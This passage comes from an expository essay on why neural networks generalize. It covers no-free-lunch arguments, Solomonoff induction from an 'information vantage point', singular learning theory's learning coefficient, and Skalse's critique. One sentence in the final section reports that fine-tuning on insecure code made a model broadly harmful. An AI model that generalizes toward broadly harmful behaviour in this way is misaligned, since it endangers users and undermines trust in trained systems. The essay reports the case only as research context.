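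They regard explanations restricted to one kind of data as a partial retreat from the classical theorems, which hold for any domain. Researchers would have to find out which preference suits the data in each field. That preference need not be for simplicity, since on some tasks the functions that predict best are more complex than those standard networks favor.

### Short programs and what one already knows

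Ebtekar and colleagues try to keep the generality. They start from the no-free-lunch problem, which is that examples alone don't favor any answer for a new input. Experience with earlier tasks doesn't help, because predicting the next task from past ones is a learning problem with the same difficulty.

Evolution also needs some bias that comes before all experience. Suppose each creature in a population is born with one of the possible functions. Each day the creatures receive an input x, and only those that answer x survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all survivors give the right answers for those three. But if every function was equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 survivors will get a new input right on the fourth day.

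Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias toward accessible information, meaning information that we can obtain from what we already have using a short string. Writing out *Hamlet* takes a long string, a compressed version is shorter, and someone who knows the play or can look it up needs only a very short one. They call everything we already have, including programming languages and data, our information vantage point. The language of description is then no longer a free choice. A language built around f₂ would be reasonable to use if we already had it, but we could construct it only after seeing the three examples.

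The ideal learner on this view is a version of Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Here the programs can also consult everything at the vantage point. Averaging has a useful property. If a program has a weight of w, the average never does worse than that program by more than log₂(1/w) bits in total, however long the data. For a weight of 1/1,000 this is about 10 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues strengthen this to

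loss of the ideal learner − loss of a rival ≤ I(rival : data) + a constant

Here, I is the amount of information the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is available at the vantage point. A rival can do much better only if someone has already built part of the answer into it. There is also a proof that no short program can create such information from nothing.

This answers the problem of language, and a theorem supports it. It gives a reason to prefer short programs, because no accessible alternative is much better. As Ebtekar and colleagues say, this doesn't guarantee that the preferred program will predict well. If the data were coin tosses, the ideal learner would satisfy the theorem and still be right only half the time. Its success on real data again depends on the data having structure that a short program can capture.

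The theorem also covers an ideal learner that no computer can run. Applying it to networks requires showing that they approximate this learner, and the evidence for that is preliminary. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that the functions a narrow network can compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that narrow networks are related to short programs but not the same as them, and they leave open whether wide networks' preference for such functions extends to short programs in general.

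### Large regions of weights

The same question arises for singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to study learners in which many weight settings compute the same function. It describes in more detail why some settings attract more probability than others. Suppose one weight w can vary around a perfect fit at w = 0. If the training loss is w², then w must lie within 0.01 of zero to keep the loss below 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴, it only has to lie within 0.1, so ten times as much of the weight's range fits that well. The theory summarizes this by a number λ, the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With n examples, the probability of a region that fits perfectly is roughly proportional to

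n^(−λ)

so a Bayesian learner increasingly favors regions with a low λ as the data grow.

Joar Skalse objected in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory explains which weights a learner prefers but not why those weights predict well. The volume hypothesis has the same problem, because a region's accuracy depends on the target and its size does not. If the rule "a is 1" from the three-input example occupies a broad region and "a and b are both 1" occupies a narrow one, the learner will favor the first rule even when the second is true.

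The theory does connect a property of the weights to error on new data. For a Bayesian learner whose network can represent the true function, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n when the number of training examples, n, is large. With λ = 500 and 50,000 examples, that is 0.01. But this λ is specific to the true function, and the same network can have a much higher λ for another target. A low λ therefore describes how well the network suits the task, and the result depends on that fit just as the compression bound depends on the data being compressible.

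Another reply is that broad regions and simplicity are connected. If many weights can change without affecting a function, fewer weights are needed to specify it, so it should have a shorter description. This would help explain why networks favor simple functions, but only if simplicity is measured by something other than λ, since otherwise the claim is true by definition. Good prediction also requires that real tasks have simple solutions, as people sympathetic to the theory acknowledge.

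### Incomplete or empty

Several of the earlier explanations only have to account for what the network learned, so they don't need the missing step of showing that it predicts well. When fine-tuning on insecure code made a model broadly harmful, the question was why that happened, and answering it doesn't require showing that this was a good way to generalize. Likewise, a formula that predicts which image a diffusion model will generate can be correct even if the image is poor.

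This gap leaves the explanations incomplete when they are also meant to explain good prediction. The greedy account of matrix factorization and the measured prior over functions both still predict what training produces, and changing the starting weights changes the result as expected. These findings don't depend on the word "simple" and would hold even if simple functions predicted badly. In both cases, researchers also knew the target, so they could check whether the preference suited it.

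To explain why a network predicts well on photographs and text, we need to know both that training prefers a certain kind of function and that functions of this kind suit the task. The experiment with random labels shows that the first fact is not enough.

The second fact, that real data are simple, can also become a dormitive virtue. If the only evidence for it is that networks predict the data well, then citing it just restates the question. The size of a compressed network and the correlations in a set of photographs are better evidence, because researchers can measure both without looking at test accuracy. Neither yet measures how simple the rule is that connects photographs to their labels. If researchers had such a measurement for many tasks, they could predict which ones a given network should do well on.
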